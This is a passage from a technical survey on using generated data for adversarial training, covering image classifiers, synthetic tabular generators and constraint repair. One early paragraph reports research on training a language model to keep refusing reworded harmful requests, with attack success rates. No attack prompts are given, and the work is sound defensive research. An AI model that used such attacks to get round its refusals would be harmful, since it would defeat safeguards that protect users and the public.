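Pixels vary almost continuously and many table columns do not, but this difference is probably not the main reason why generated data work less well for tables. Text consists entirely of discrete symbols, and generated data do not fail there.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trained language models to keep refusing harmful requests when someone rewords them. Their defence has the same two levels as the one for images. A diffusion model for text supplies many varied requests as the generated data. The inner attack then makes a worst-case change to each request, and training teaches the model to refuse it anyway. The attack shifts the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model instead of swapping the words themselves, since those numbers can vary continuously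 and words can't.

Researchers tested five kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a failure if any attack succeeded. For Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, the failure rate was 100% with no extra defence and 88% after adversarial training on a fixed set of requests. Adversarial training on generated requests lowered it to 36%. When the model was trained on generated requests without the inner attack, the rate was 88%, so the defence needed both generated data and the inner attack, as it does for images.

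The strongest of the five attacks generates its requests the same way the defence does, so the test favoured this defence. Against some of the other attacks, training on generated requests worked no better than training on the fixed set. Both forms of adversarial training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that the method fails simply because data are discrete.

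Text has two advantages over a table of loans. The words in a sentence don't have to satisfy exact arithmetic, so a slightly odd request is still a request. The text generator had also already learned from a vast amount of other writing, whereas a tabular generator usually learns from one table. *CDMD* (2026) tries to remove the second difference by building a separate small diffusion process for each column and training one shared network across tables with different columns. Categories are still difficult to handle, because each table tends to have its own, whereas language models can share one vocabulary across all their texts.

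## Which properties of generated data make a classifier robust

Researchers who are optimistic about generated tables expect classifiers to become more robust when the generated rows match the statistics of the real data more closely. Those who stress structure care more about whether each row is valid. Nearly all the relevant theory and experiments come from work on images, so both views depend on how well those findings carry over to tables.

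### Four conditions

Gowal and colleagues asked when training on generated images would make a classifier as robust as training on the real distribution with perfect labels. Their answer builds on three conditions that Rebuffi and colleagues proposed earlier in 2021. Here, a realistic image is one that the real distribution can produce.

- Accurate labels: the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is right about every realistic image.
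- Matching distribution: the generator produces any given set of realistic images exactly as often as the real distribution does.
- No fooling samples: the generator never produces an image that an attacker could have made from a realistic one and that the labeller puts in a different class.
- Coverage: every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing among the samples, however small.

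If the classifier has limited capacity, meaning that it can't represent every possible function of an image, the generated images only need accurate labels and the same distribution as real images. The average loss over generated images then equals the average loss over real ones, so the same parameters minimise both.

Accurate labels, coverage and the absence of fooling samples are enough to make a classifier with unlimited capacity robust, even if the generated distribution differs from the real one. Such a classifier can label every generated image correctly under every permitted change, provided no two nearby images have different labels, and excluding fooling samples prevents those conflicts. The loss can then reach zero on all generated images. When it does, it is also zero on real images, because the generated images cover every realistic region. How often each kind of image appears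 doesn't matter, because the network never has to give up accuracy on rare images to fit common ones.

(Strictly, the argument needs a little more. Two samples 1.5ε apart are out of each other's reach, but an image halfway between them is within reach of both. If their labels differ, no classifier can be robust on both, so samples with different labels have to be more than 2ε apart.)

Both proofs show that a classifier will match the ideal one if certain conditions hold, but neither shows that any of those conditions is necessary. A network that already classifies every aeroplane robustly might be just as robust if the generator made half as many aeroplanes, although the distribution would no longer match. A network might also recognise a grey frog after training only on green ones. The unlimited-capacity proof doesn't account for this kind of generalisation, because a network with unlimited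 capacity could assign any label to a frog it wasn't trained on.

Both proofs also deal with whole distributions, so they do not show how many images to generate. No real labeller is right about every image, either. Practitioners therefore need to know how much robustness a classifier loses as the data fall short of each condition.

### What happens when the conditions fail

The crudest images Gowal and colleagues tried were the Gaussian samples, which added 0.93 points of robust accuracy. For each class, they compressed the photographs to 200 coordinates, fitted a Gaussian to those coordinates, and converted random points from it back into images, which came out as coloured blurs.

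The best mixture, 80% photographs and 20% blurs, raised robust accuracy by about as much as TRADES or weight averaging does. Every mixture with 50% to 90% photographs helped. Below 50%, robust accuracy fell, as one would expect if a network with limited capacity has to use too much of it on blurs.

The blurry images clearly don't match the real distribution, so Gowal and colleagues explain the gain by coverage, since a Gaussian gives every region some probability. Strictly, the images don't meet the coverage condition either, because 200 coordinates can't express all the detail in an image of 3,072 numbers. Generated data can evidently help without meeting the conditions, although improving a classifier is easier than making it match the ideal one.

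Gowal and colleagues also tested poor labels by using a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate to label a million images from DDPM, the early diffusion model behind their best results. WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15%, and the larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 59.83%. With the usual labeller, which was 95.68% accurate, and the best mixture of images, the same networks reached 60.73% and 63.58%. Getting about a quarter of the labels wrong therefore lowered the result by at most 2.6 points for the smaller network and 3.8 for the larger one.

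*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* compared three classifiers, each at least 98.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, and found that they gave different labels to as many as 10% of DDPM's images. Some of those images were also hard for a person to label. Discarding images that two of the classifiers labelled differently, both with low confidence, raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The conditions on the distribution are harder to test, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore used the output of BigGAN as a stand-in for the true distribution. They trained classifiers on mixtures of BigGAN images and Gaussian blurs, then tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of blurs fell, classifiers of every size approached perfect robust accuracy, and the differences between them shrank.

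To test coverage separately, they fixed the share of blurs at 99% and filled the remaining 1% with BigGAN images from between zero and ten of the classes. Robust accuracy rose as they included more classes, and it rose much more for large networks. With all ten classes present, WideResNet-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than the small ResNet-18. This fits well with the theory that a large network, unlike a small one, can tolerate a mostly unrealistic training set as long as it has coverage.

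Coverage in that experiment meant only whether a whole class was present. A generator of photographs or loan records is more likely to leave out unusual members of a class than the entire class.

On ImageNet, adding five million DDPM images raised ResNet-152's accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%. The smaller ResNet-50 barely improved, from 42.57% to 42.75%. Gowal and colleagues see this as further evidence that network capacity matters, though the larger network's gain was also small.

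### Five generators compared

Besides FID, Gowal and colleagues estimated each generator's coverage, which is the share of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs that are the closest match to at least one generated sample. They took 10,000 samples from each generator and used the features of an image-recognition network to find the test photograph most similar to each sample. Real training photographs score 52.27%, so that is roughly the best a generator can do.

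The table gives results for WideResNet-28-10 trained on a million generated images mixed with the originals in the best proportion. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder and StyleGAN2 is a GAN.

| Generator | FID (lower is closer) | Coverage of test photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 55.99% |
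| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images produce a classifier 2.56 points less robust. Coverage ranks all five generators in the same order as the robustness of the classifiers trained on their images, and Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage captures something FID misses.

The evidence for coverage is weaker than the ordering of the models suggests. StyleGAN2 and DDPM differ by less than one point of coverage, and StyleGAN2 scores higher when the comparison uses training photographs instead of test photographs (50.16% against 49.07%). From VDVAE to BigGAN, coverage rises by more than five points, but robust accuracy rises by only half a point. Gowal and colleagues also advise caution because the measure depends on distances in a feature space, which may not reflect real similarity.

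They had also kept only the fifth of the VDVAE and BigGAN images that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but had not filtered the others this way. Filtering improved VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44 and worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78, so the differences in the table reflect filtering as well as the choice of generator.

Training without any original photographs gives stronger evidence that variety matters. A classifier trained on a million BigGAN images had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on CIFAR-10's test photographs. For DDPM, the figures were about 64% and 58.43%. BigGAN's images were evidently so easy and so alike that a classifier could become highly robust on them without learning to handle real photographs. Most of this weakness doesn't show in the table's results for mixed training data, because the original photographs supply some of the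 variety that BigGAN lacks.

Generated images can also be too similar to the training photographs. Mixup, an older technique, blends pairs of training photographs. Its images have an FID of 7.71, better than BigGAN's, but about 90% of them are closer to a training photograph than to any test photograph or other blend. Earlier work had found that mixup was no better for adversarial training than simple cropping and flipping.

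### When FID does predict robustness

Wang and colleagues found a much closer link between FID and robust accuracy by varying a single generator, the newer diffusion model EDM. A diffusion model can remove noise in a few large steps or many small ones, and too few steps leave visible faults. The team generated a million images at each of several step counts, with and without class conditioning, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on each set.

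| Version of EDM | Denoising steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% |
| Class-conditional | 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% |
| Unconditional | 5 | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| Unconditional | 10 | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| Unconditional | 20 | 1.963 | 62.45% |
| Unconditional | 40 | 2.011 | 62.24% |

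Within each version, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy, and both are best at 20 steps. Most of the improvement comes between 5 and 10 steps. Beyond that, the differences are often not much larger than the 0.12-point variation between repeated runs.

The link between FID and robustness is weaker when class-conditional images are compared with unconditional ones. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.477 gave 62.81% robust accuracy, while unconditional images with a better FID of 1.963 gave 62.45%. This may be because the class-conditional images had more accurate labels, as the generator was given each image's class.

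FID also fails to predict robustness across the two studies. EDM's five-step images have a worse FID than VDVAE's (35.54 against 26.44), but they raised WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy by 3.4 points over training without generated images, while VDVAE's raised it by 1.1. The two baselines were almost identical (54.37% and 54.44%), although the training recipes differed in other ways.

All these results could be explained by low fidelity and low variety, which FID combines into one number, harming robustness to different degrees. Changing the number of steps affects how clean the same generator's images are but probably leaves their variety much the same, so FID mostly tracks fidelity in that case. Different generators can have the same FID for different reasons. For example, one may produce blurred images while another leaves out some kinds of image.

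### A bound on how robustness transfers

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* replaces FID with a distance that has a proven connection to robustness. It begins with the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D:

Rob(h, D) = E over (x, y) from D [ distance from x to the nearest input that h does not label y ]

A larger value means that an attacker has to make larger changes on average. The distance between the real distribution D and the generated distribution G is the conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd(D, G). To compute it, match the real examples of each class with generated examples of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, then average over the classes. If both distributions contain the classes in the same proportions, every classifier h satisfies

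|Rob(h, G) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, G)

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance from a real example to the nearest misclassified input is at most the distance to its generated partner plus the distance from that partner to the misclassified input nearest to it. Averaging over all pairs, and then repeating the argument with the real and generated examples swapped, gives the bound.

A small example shows how fidelity and coverage both enter. Let each input be a single number, and let h label positive numbers "plus" and negative numbers "minus". The real plus examples are 2 and 6, equally common, and the minus examples are their mirror images. The average distance to a mistake is 4. Three generators for the plus class (with mirrored minus examples) give these results:

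| Generated plus examples | Distance from real data | Robustness on generated data | Robustness on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 only | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The first generator reaches the bound exactly. The second is equally far from the real data but does no harm on average. The third produces only perfect examples but never produces a 2, so matching the real data means moving half of its samples 4 units, and the classifier looks 50% more robust than it is.

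The bound also separates two possible drops in robustness, one from the generated training examples to new generated examples and another from generated to real examples. Generating more data reduces only the first drop, while the second depends on the generator. Mixing in a proportion p of fresh real examples during training multiplies the bound by 1 − p.

The paper constructs cases that reach this bound exactly, so no other bound that depends only on this distance can be tighter for every pair of distributions. The bound's main limitation is that it concerns the average change needed to fool a classifier, while benchmarks measure the share of examples that survive an attack of fixed size. Suppose fooling one classifier takes a change of 10/255 on every image, and fooling another takes 20/255 on half the images and almost nothing on the rest. Their average robustness is nearly the same,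 but their robust accuracies at 8/255 are 100% and 50%.

### Choosing a generator

The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to compute from samples of high-dimensional data, so the paper introduces a substitute, ARC, based on how well a classifier can tell generated images from real ones under adversarial attack.

An ordinary classifier is useless for this because it is too good. A ResNet-18 separated real from generated images with at least 98.3% accuracy for all seven generators tested, including DDPM. But if an attacker may alter every image by up to ε, the small traces that give a generator away soon disappear. Larger differences, such as strange shapes, survive bigger changes. ARC adds up the classifier's advantage over guessing as the attacks grow stronger:

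ARC(D, G) = ∫ (best accuracy when the attacker may change each image by ε − 1/2) dε

The researchers trained a new discriminator adversarially at each attack strength to estimate this measure, so it takes much more computation than FID. For each generator, they then trained a ten-class ResNet-18 on a million generated images, without any originals, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
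|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID's ranking is off by 1.7 places on average. WGAN-ALP has the worst FID of the seven but beats DiffBigGAN by 11 points, although DiffBigGAN's FID is much better. Only DDPM's images did better than the original training photographs, which gave 48.7%.

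This is good evidence against using FID to choose among generators. The evidence for ARC is encouraging but limited, since it comes from seven generators and one dataset. The theory proves only that cwd(D, G) is at least 4 · ARC(D, G), so a large ARC proves that two distributions are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close. Like FID, ARC can't detect copying, because no discriminator could distinguish a copied training photograph from the original.

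### Why attack strength matters

Xing, Song and Cheng studied the same procedure statistically in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They found that a high-quality generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, and that a poor one still helps somewhat. They proposed an algorithm that adapts to the quality of the generated data.

A regression with one variable shows how the strength of the attack can matter. Suppose the quantity to predict, y, always equals the input x, which follows a bell curve around zero. The model predicts w·x, and an attacker may shift x by up to ε. The worst possible error is then

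|x| · |1 − w| + ε · |w|

Without an attacker, w = 1 is best however widely x varies. With ε = 0.5, the w that minimises the average squared error is 1 when the standard deviation of x is 1, and 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.5. It is zero when the standard deviation is 0.3, because x then varies too little relative to ε to be worth using.

Training a robust model therefore requires information about how the inputs are distributed as well as how they relate to the labels. Examples without human labels provide information about the input distribution, which is one reason they can help robustness more than ordinary accuracy. However, a result about high-quality generators does not show whether one can be trained on a small dataset.

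*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to regression with many variables and to two-layer neural networks. Both are still far simpler than a WideResNet trained on photographs.

### Whether image quality is the main cause

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* suggests that image quality, which previous work largely credits for the success of generated data, may not be the most important factor. The evidence comes from how classifiers represent images internally.

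One test measures how many independent directions a classifier needs. The researchers took the list of numbers that a CIFAR-10 classifier computes just before its final decision, found the directions in which this list varies most, and kept only the top few. A WideResNet-28-10 needed 14 directions to keep 99% of its clean accuracy when trained without generated images, and 11 when trained with them.

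A second test, on ImageNet, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a classifier's activations from a small number of active features. They did this more accurately for classifiers trained with generated images, which suggests that those classifiers learned features that are easier to separate.

On this account, generated images may help partly because they are simpler. The paper cites earlier work showing that diffusion images are easier to classify than real photographs. Gowal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the classifier trained only on DDPM images was nearly six points more robust on new DDPM images than on real ones. Simpler examples could make a network rely on a few dependable features and ignore details that an attacker can exploit.

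This evidence is only suggestive. The fall from 14 directions to 11 is small, and the paper's own training method, which aligns the classifier with a diffusion model's activations, improved robustness while raising the number from 14 to 42. A classifier can therefore become more robust without needing fewer directions. The researchers also didn't vary image quality in these tests, as Wang and colleagues did by changing the number of denoising steps. Simpler images aren't always better either, since BigGAN's were easier to classify robustly than DDPM's but much less useful.

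### Selecting samples

Selecting the most realistic generated images, a potentially easier alternative to building a better generator, gained little in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, despite the four-point gap between the most and least realistic groups. The paper scored realism with its adversarially trained discriminator. Choosing the best 10 million of 15 million DDPM images, instead of 10 million at random, added 0.1 points for ResNet-18 and 0.3 for the larger WideResNet-34-10 at 8/255. When the threat model instead limited the overall size of the change, the gains were 0.4 and 0.7 points.

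One reason may be that DDPM's average image was already good enough. Selecting only the most typical images could also reduce variety, which would cancel part of the gain, although the paper didn't test this.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, imitate only the real images that the network is slow to learn. To find them, they divide the training set into two groups early in training, according to the network's outputs, and pick the group with the higher average loss. They add noise to each image in that group and use a diffusion model to remove the noise, which gives a new image with the same main features but different incidental detail.

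Imitating only this slow 30–40% of the training set worked better than imitating all of it, and improved test accuracy by up to 2.8%. Repeating the slow images more than once could do harm because the network also learned their incidental details.

This method deliberately makes the training distribution differ from the real one, which gives a reason to doubt that the two need to match. But Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary training, and the results might differ under adversarial training. An image that a network learns slowly may lie close to another class, so the attack could push it across the boundary.

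### What the conditions predict for tables

Accurate labels are easier to get for some tables than for others. TabPFNv2 recognised nearly all the unaltered phishing addresses but only about 60% of the bad loans. Two borrowers with identical records can also have different outcomes, so no labeller can be right about every loan. Other things equal, generated rows should therefore help more with phishing than with credit. The experiment with the 74.47% labeller suggests that poor labels would reduce the benefit without removing it. A generator that takes the class as an input needs no labeller, but it has to learn which loans fail, which is no easier than labelling them.

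Matching the real data's distribution should matter most when the network is small. If a generator produces many impossible rows, a small network has to use part of its capacity to classify them, while a large one can learn them with little loss of accuracy on the real rows. A study that tests only one size of network could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm from impossible rows.

Fooling samples may be more common in tables. For a linear classifier with n equally important inputs, a deliberate attack changes the classifier's score by about √n times as much as random errors of the same size. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, so a generator's random errors almost never act like an attack. It is only about 8 for a phishing record with 63 columns. The columns of real tables are rarely equally important, and an error in one decisive column could change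 the label by itself. Class-conditional generators have a similar problem if they put a row on the wrong side of its class boundary.

Generated tables are likely to have poor coverage of rare categories and unusual combinations of column values. If a generator never produces a particular employment status, the classifier gets no generated examples of it, however accurate the other rows are. The original rows can make up for this only if they include enough such cases.

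A generator that gets every instalment slightly wrong breaks an exact rule between columns, so it produces no valid loans and the coverage condition, taken literally, fails completely. The same error matters less under the conditional Wasserstein bound, because a 1% error in the instalment moves each row only a short distance and can change average robustness by no more than that distance. If the bound is the better guide, small violations of such rules should do little harm to training, and leaving out groups of borrowers should do more.

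### An experiment to separate fidelity from coverage

Comparing generators can't show which fault does more damage, because a better generator usually reduces both. Gowal and colleagues used BigGAN as a stand-in for reality, which suggests a cleaner design. For tables, a researcher can treat a large set of real rows as the output of a perfect generator, then damage the rows in controlled ways.

1. Take a large table such as the botnet dataset. Set aside test rows, choose a small set of original training rows, and treat the remaining rows as the perfect generator's output.
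2. To reduce fidelity, add small errors to the cells of those rows, some of which break the domain constraints. Keep every type of row represented, in the original proportions.
3. To reduce coverage, remove whole groups of similar rows within each class and leave the remaining rows untouched. Replace the missing rows with other real rows from the same class, so that the number of rows and the balance of classes stay the same.
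4. Choose the amount of damage so that both versions lie at about the same conditional Wasserstein distance from the undamaged data. The transfer bound is then the same for both.
5. Train small and large networks adversarially on each version, with and without the original rows, and use the true labels throughout.
6. Measure robust accuracy under a constrained attack such as CAA, separately for test rows from the removed groups and for all other test rows.

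If fidelity matters more, the classifier trained on the version with small errors should be less robust across the test set. If coverage matters more, the classifier trained on the version with missing groups should be less robust, mostly on test rows from those groups. The theory also predicts that a larger network will recover more of the robustness lost to small errors than of that lost to missing groups. Repeating the experiment with random label errors would show whether either fault matters as much as a poor labeller does.

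## How synthetic tables depart from real ones

Deliberately damaging real rows would show how much harm each kind of fault does, but not which faults existing generators produce. Most of the evidence on that concerns the five generators in Tabular Bench: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues had already tested the same five in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024).

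### How the generators make a row

A neural network works on numbers, so every generator first encodes the columns. WGAN is a general-purpose GAN that wasn't designed for tables. The version tested here rescales each continuous column by its minimum and maximum, and represents each category as a list of zeros with a single 1. TableGAN uses the same rescaling and adds a third network that learns how the label depends on the other columns, so that fewer rows have a label that doesn't fit the rest of the row.

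Simple rescaling works badly when a column has several peaks, as loan amounts do if borrowers prefer round figures. In *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) found more than one peak in 57 of the 123 continuous columns they examined. Their generator, CTGAN, encodes such a column in three steps.

1. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the column. Suppose that loan amounts have peaks near 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 dollars.
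2. For each value, compute how likely it is to belong to each curve, and draw one curve with those probabilities. A loan of 10,400 dollars would almost always get the middle one.
3. Record which curve it was, and the value's distance from the centre of that curve divided by four standard deviations. If the middle curve has a standard deviation of 500 dollars, the loan becomes "second peak, 0.2".

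The generator produces a peak and a position, which software turns back into dollars. When Xu and colleagues went back to simple rescaling, classifiers trained on CTGAN's rows lost 25.7 points of F1. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged rows that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier flags.)

A GAN can also leave out rare categories. If a category appears in one row in 200, the network that evaluates the output will hardly detect its absence. Xu and colleagues report that a single category fills over 90% of the rows in 636 of their 1,048 discrete columns. That figure overstates how common such imbalance is in ordinary tables, because 930 of the 1,048 columns come from MNIST images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as a column.

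CTGAN handles rare categories by choosing which category its generator should produce. At each training step, it picks a discrete column at random, then one of that column's categories with probability proportional to the logarithm of its count. It conditions the generator to produce rows in that category and compares them with real rows from the same category.

The botnet dataset has about 143,000 training rows, of which 0.74%, or about 1,060, are botnet traffic. When CTGAN picks the label column during training, it chooses a class in proportion to the natural logarithm of its count. The logarithms are about 7.0 for botnet traffic and 11.9 for the other class, so CTGAN conditions the generator on botnet traffic 37% of the time. After training, it can draw categories at their real frequencies to restore the original balance. Using real frequencies during training lowered F1 by 17.8 points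 on average. On a table of credit-card fraud, F1 fell to zero.

TVAE uses CTGAN's encoding but replaces the GAN with a variational autoencoder. GOGGLE learns a graph of the dependencies between columns, then generates each column from its neighbours in the graph.

### Broken constraints

Stoian and colleagues trained all five generators on six tables with known linear constraints. For example, a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level can't be below the lowest. The table gives the share of generated rows that broke at least one constraint.

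| Generator | Phishing (8 rules) | Diabetes (31) | Loans (4) | Credit lines (7) | Steel faults (4) | News articles (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 11.1% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 70.7% | 45.6% |
| TableGAN | 4.9% | 96.4% | 6.1% | 45.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| CTGAN | 3.1% | 99.9% | 11.8% | 41.6% | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| TVAE | 3.0% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 66.4% | 50.3% |
| GOGGLE | 5.9% | 78.2% | 13.1% | 47.3% | 63.7% | 44.8% |

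The low violation rates for loans are misleading because they cover only four linear rules. They leave out the non-linear ones, such as the instalment formula, so a row could satisfy all four and still describe an impossible loan.

The share of generated rows that are valid depends on the number of rules as well as how well the generator learns each one. Suppose each rule holds in 99% of rows, independently of the others. Tabular Bench's intensive-care dataset has 31 rules, so about 73% of generated rows would be valid (0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73). The botnet dataset has 360 rules, so only about 3% would be valid (0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.03). For 90% of botnet rows to be valid, each rule would have to hold in about 99.97% of them.

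This estimate is too pessimistic because real violations are not independent. In the diabetes table, GOGGLE's rows broke 10.6% of the 31 rules on average. If the violations were independent, at least 97% of the rows would break some rule, but the measured share was 78.2%. The violations are evidently concentrated in some of the rows.

### Repairing a row

Stoian and colleagues correct invalid rows with a constraint layer, a final step that moves each one to a nearby valid row.

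1. Put the columns in order, preferably starting with those the generator reproduces best.
2. Combine the rules to find out what each column must satisfy to leave a legal value for the columns after it. If the first column must be at least as large as the second, and the second must exceed 5, then the first must exceed 5 too.
3. Go through the row in order. For each column, work out the lowest and highest values that the rules allow, given the columns already repaired, and set

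repaired value = min( max(generated value, lowest), highest )

Under the two rules in step 2, the row (7, 3) becomes 7 and a number just above 5. The row (3, 3) shows why the second step is necessary. A layer that checked only the rules as written could leave the first 3 unchanged, and then no value in the second column would be valid. The combined rule moves both values to just above 5.

The layer reduced every violation rate in the table to zero. To measure its effect on usefulness, Stoian and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the generated rows and tested them on real ones. When the layer was used during the generator's training, average F1 rose from 0.344 to 0.409 for GOGGLE and from 0.330 to 0.375 for TableGAN. It rose by 0.02 for WGAN and 0.01 for TVAE. CTGAN, whose rows were the most useful to begin with, did not improve.

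They also tried adding the layer only after the generator had finished training. This removed every violation too, but no generator's average F1 changed by more than 0.005 in either direction. Broken linear rules therefore seem to cost an ordinary classifier very little. The gains in the first experiment probably came from the generator learning better with the layer in place. (A repaired row isn't necessarily realistic, so the repair may also have replaced one error with another.)

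Many rules are too complicated for this layer. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends it to either-or and if-then rules. One rule for house sales, for example, is that a house in zip code 98004 or 98005 must cost more than 400,000 dollars. Such rules can leave a column with several separate permitted ranges, and the new layer moves an invalid value to the nearest edge of a permitted range.

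With these rules included, more than half the rows were invalid in 13 of 25 combinations of generator and table, and all the rows were invalid in five. The older layer, which handles only the linear rules, left up to 100% of rows invalid. The new layer left no invalid rows and improved F1 over the unconstrained generator in 19 of 20 classification cases. It still can't express non-linear rules such as the instalment formula.

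Discarding invalid rows works worse than repairing them. It lowered F1 in 17 of the 20 cases, including a fall from 0.717 to 0.420 for TVAE on the credit-line table. Discarding rows probably removes some kinds of customer almost entirely. For the house sales table, where every generated row was invalid, Stoian and Giunchiglia couldn't collect enough valid rows in 24 hours.

### Lost links between columns

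A row can obey every rule and still combine values that rarely occur together. The steel table records the left and right edges of each fault, and the right coordinate can't be smaller than the left. In 68.4% of real rows, the two coordinates are nearly equal, within a narrow band around the rule's limit. On average across the five generators, only 16.9% of generated rows fell in that band. The other generated rows had too wide a gap between the edges or had the edges in the wrong order. When the generators were trained with the constraint layer, the share in the band rose to 64.2%.

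CTGAN's design may explain part of its weakness here. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that CTGAN conditions on one categorical column at a time, so it can miss patterns that involve several columns of different types. In the comparison with TabSyn, GOGGLE reproduced the relationships between pairs of columns worse than CTGAN or TVAE did, even though it is built around dependencies between columns.

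### Rare classes, missed or over-produced

CTGAN's sampling scheme makes rare classes less likely to disappear, but a synthetic table can also contain too many of them. Tabular Bench adds one synthetic row to each training batch for every real one. If the synthetic half had equal numbers of botnet and normal rows, botnet traffic would make up

0.5 × 0.74% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 25%

of the batch, or about 34 times its real share. A classifier trained on such batches would expect botnet traffic far too often. Even if the synthetic rows were perfect in every other way, it would give even odds to a connection whose real chance of being botnet traffic was about 2%.

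Some of Simonetto and colleagues' botnet detectors behaved much like this, even without adversarial training. With CTGAN's rows added, VIME labelled almost everything as botnet traffic, and its accuracy was 0.7%. It still ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic well, with an AUC of 0.972, so the main fault was its classification threshold. RLN's precision fell from 81.9% to 33.8%, while its recall hardly changed. WGAN's rows had no such effect on either network.

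Too many botnet rows can't be the whole explanation, because TabNet went the other way and flagged nothing when trained with CTGAN's rows. TabTransformer flagged nearly everything, but its AUC also fell, from 0.979 to 0.630, so it had lost much of its ability to tell the classes apart. (Several networks also collapsed under adversarial training, for reasons nobody has established.)

The loan results show a milder version of this effect. CTGAN's rows raised the share of bad loans that STG caught from 66.0% to 84.1%, but STG's precision fell from 31.7% to 26.6% and its AUC from 0.709 to 0.705. STG flagged more loans but was no better at distinguishing bad loans from good ones. This may be why Simonetto and colleagues rank CTGAN as the best augmentation for accuracy on unaltered rows, since their accuracy score counts only the class under attack.

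### Wrong labels and copied rows

It is hard to measure how often a generator gives a row the wrong label, because nobody knows whether an invented borrower would have repaid. Researchers can instead check whether the label matches what a classifier trained on real rows predicts. In *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted generated rows into five groups by this agreement and added each group to the training data in turn. The rows with the worst agreement made the classifier worse, and those in the middle helped most. Rows that the classifier could already predict easily added less new information.

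A label that disagrees with a prediction isn't necessarily wrong, since real borrowers don't always behave as predicted either. But the experiment shows that a minority of inconsistent rows can do harm. They may do more harm here than in the CIFAR-10 experiment with a poor labeller, because these training sets had at most 500 real rows.

Copied rows are the opposite problem, since nothing is wrong with them individually. As a reference point, Xu and colleagues included a method that returns the training table unchanged. Classifiers trained on this copy performed better on real test rows than those trained on generated data, with an average F1 of 0.743, compared with 0.519 for TVAE and 0.469 for CTGAN.

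One way to detect copying is to compare each synthetic row's distance to the nearest training row with its distance to the nearest real row held out from the generator's training. If the first distance is usually much smaller, the generator is reproducing its training data. Copies would add no new examples to adversarial training, so they could not be expected to prevent robust overfitting.

### What the usual quality tests miss

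Most studies of synthetic tables use some combination of three tests.

Column statistics compare the distribution of each column in the real and synthetic tables. They can miss even gross rule violations. On the loan table, the average distance between WGAN's columns and the real ones was 0.02, although all of its rows broke a rule. On the credit-line table, the distance was larger, at 0.03, but only 57% of rows broke a rule.

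In a detection test, a classifier tries to tell synthetic rows from real ones, and an AUC of 0.5 would mean that it can only guess. Stoian and colleagues measured average AUCs between 0.892 and 0.954 for the five generators, and adding the constraint layer during training lowered the highest only to 0.937. Data that is easy to detect can still be useful. Classifiers could also detect DDPM's images easily, yet those images worked very well in adversarial training.

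The third test trains classifiers on synthetic rows and tests them on real ones. It comes closest to measuring usefulness, but it measures how well synthetic rows replace real ones, not how much they help when added to them. None of the three tests involves an attack, so a generator could do well on all of them without its rows making a classifier more robust.

### Whether synthetic rows improve ordinary classifiers

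Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested supplementation directly by adding synthetic rows to real ones and checking whether accuracy rose. They used five classification tables, with between 20 and 500 real rows from each, for a total of 25 settings. They trained each generator on the real rows, added 500 synthetic ones, and averaged the accuracy of six ordinary classifiers.

| Source of the synthetic rows | Settings where average accuracy rose (of 25) |
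|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0 |
| TabDDPM | 3 |
| TVAE | 8 |
| TabDiff | 10 |
| SMOTE | 16 |
| TAP | 24 |

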